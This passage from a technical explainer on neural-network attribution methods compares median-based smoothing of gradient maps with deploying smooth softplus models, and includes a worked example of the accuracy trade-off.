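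Gan and colleagues report that their median-based smoothing slightly affected faithfulness on the original input but significantly increased "robust faithfulness", which they measure over noisy versions of the input. The increase is partly expected because the method itself aggregates maps of noisy inputs.

The other option is to deploy the smooth model itself, so that there is no surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the small network with softplus units from the start. Its plain gradient maps had about half the average frequency of the ReLU network's maps, and there was no explanation gap. EnsembleSHAP likewise explains the ensemble that makes the prediction.

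But a smoother model also makes different predictions. Replacing the ReLU in Example B with a softplus of sharpness 17 raises the output at the original input from 2 to 2.18. Feature $b$ then affects the output at a rate of 0.99, so the smoothed score is correct, but the developer must also accept the new output. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that ReLU networks typically train faster. They stopped training at a preset accuracy to make the comparison fair, so their result doesn't show whether a smooth network would be as accurate as a ReLU network after full training.
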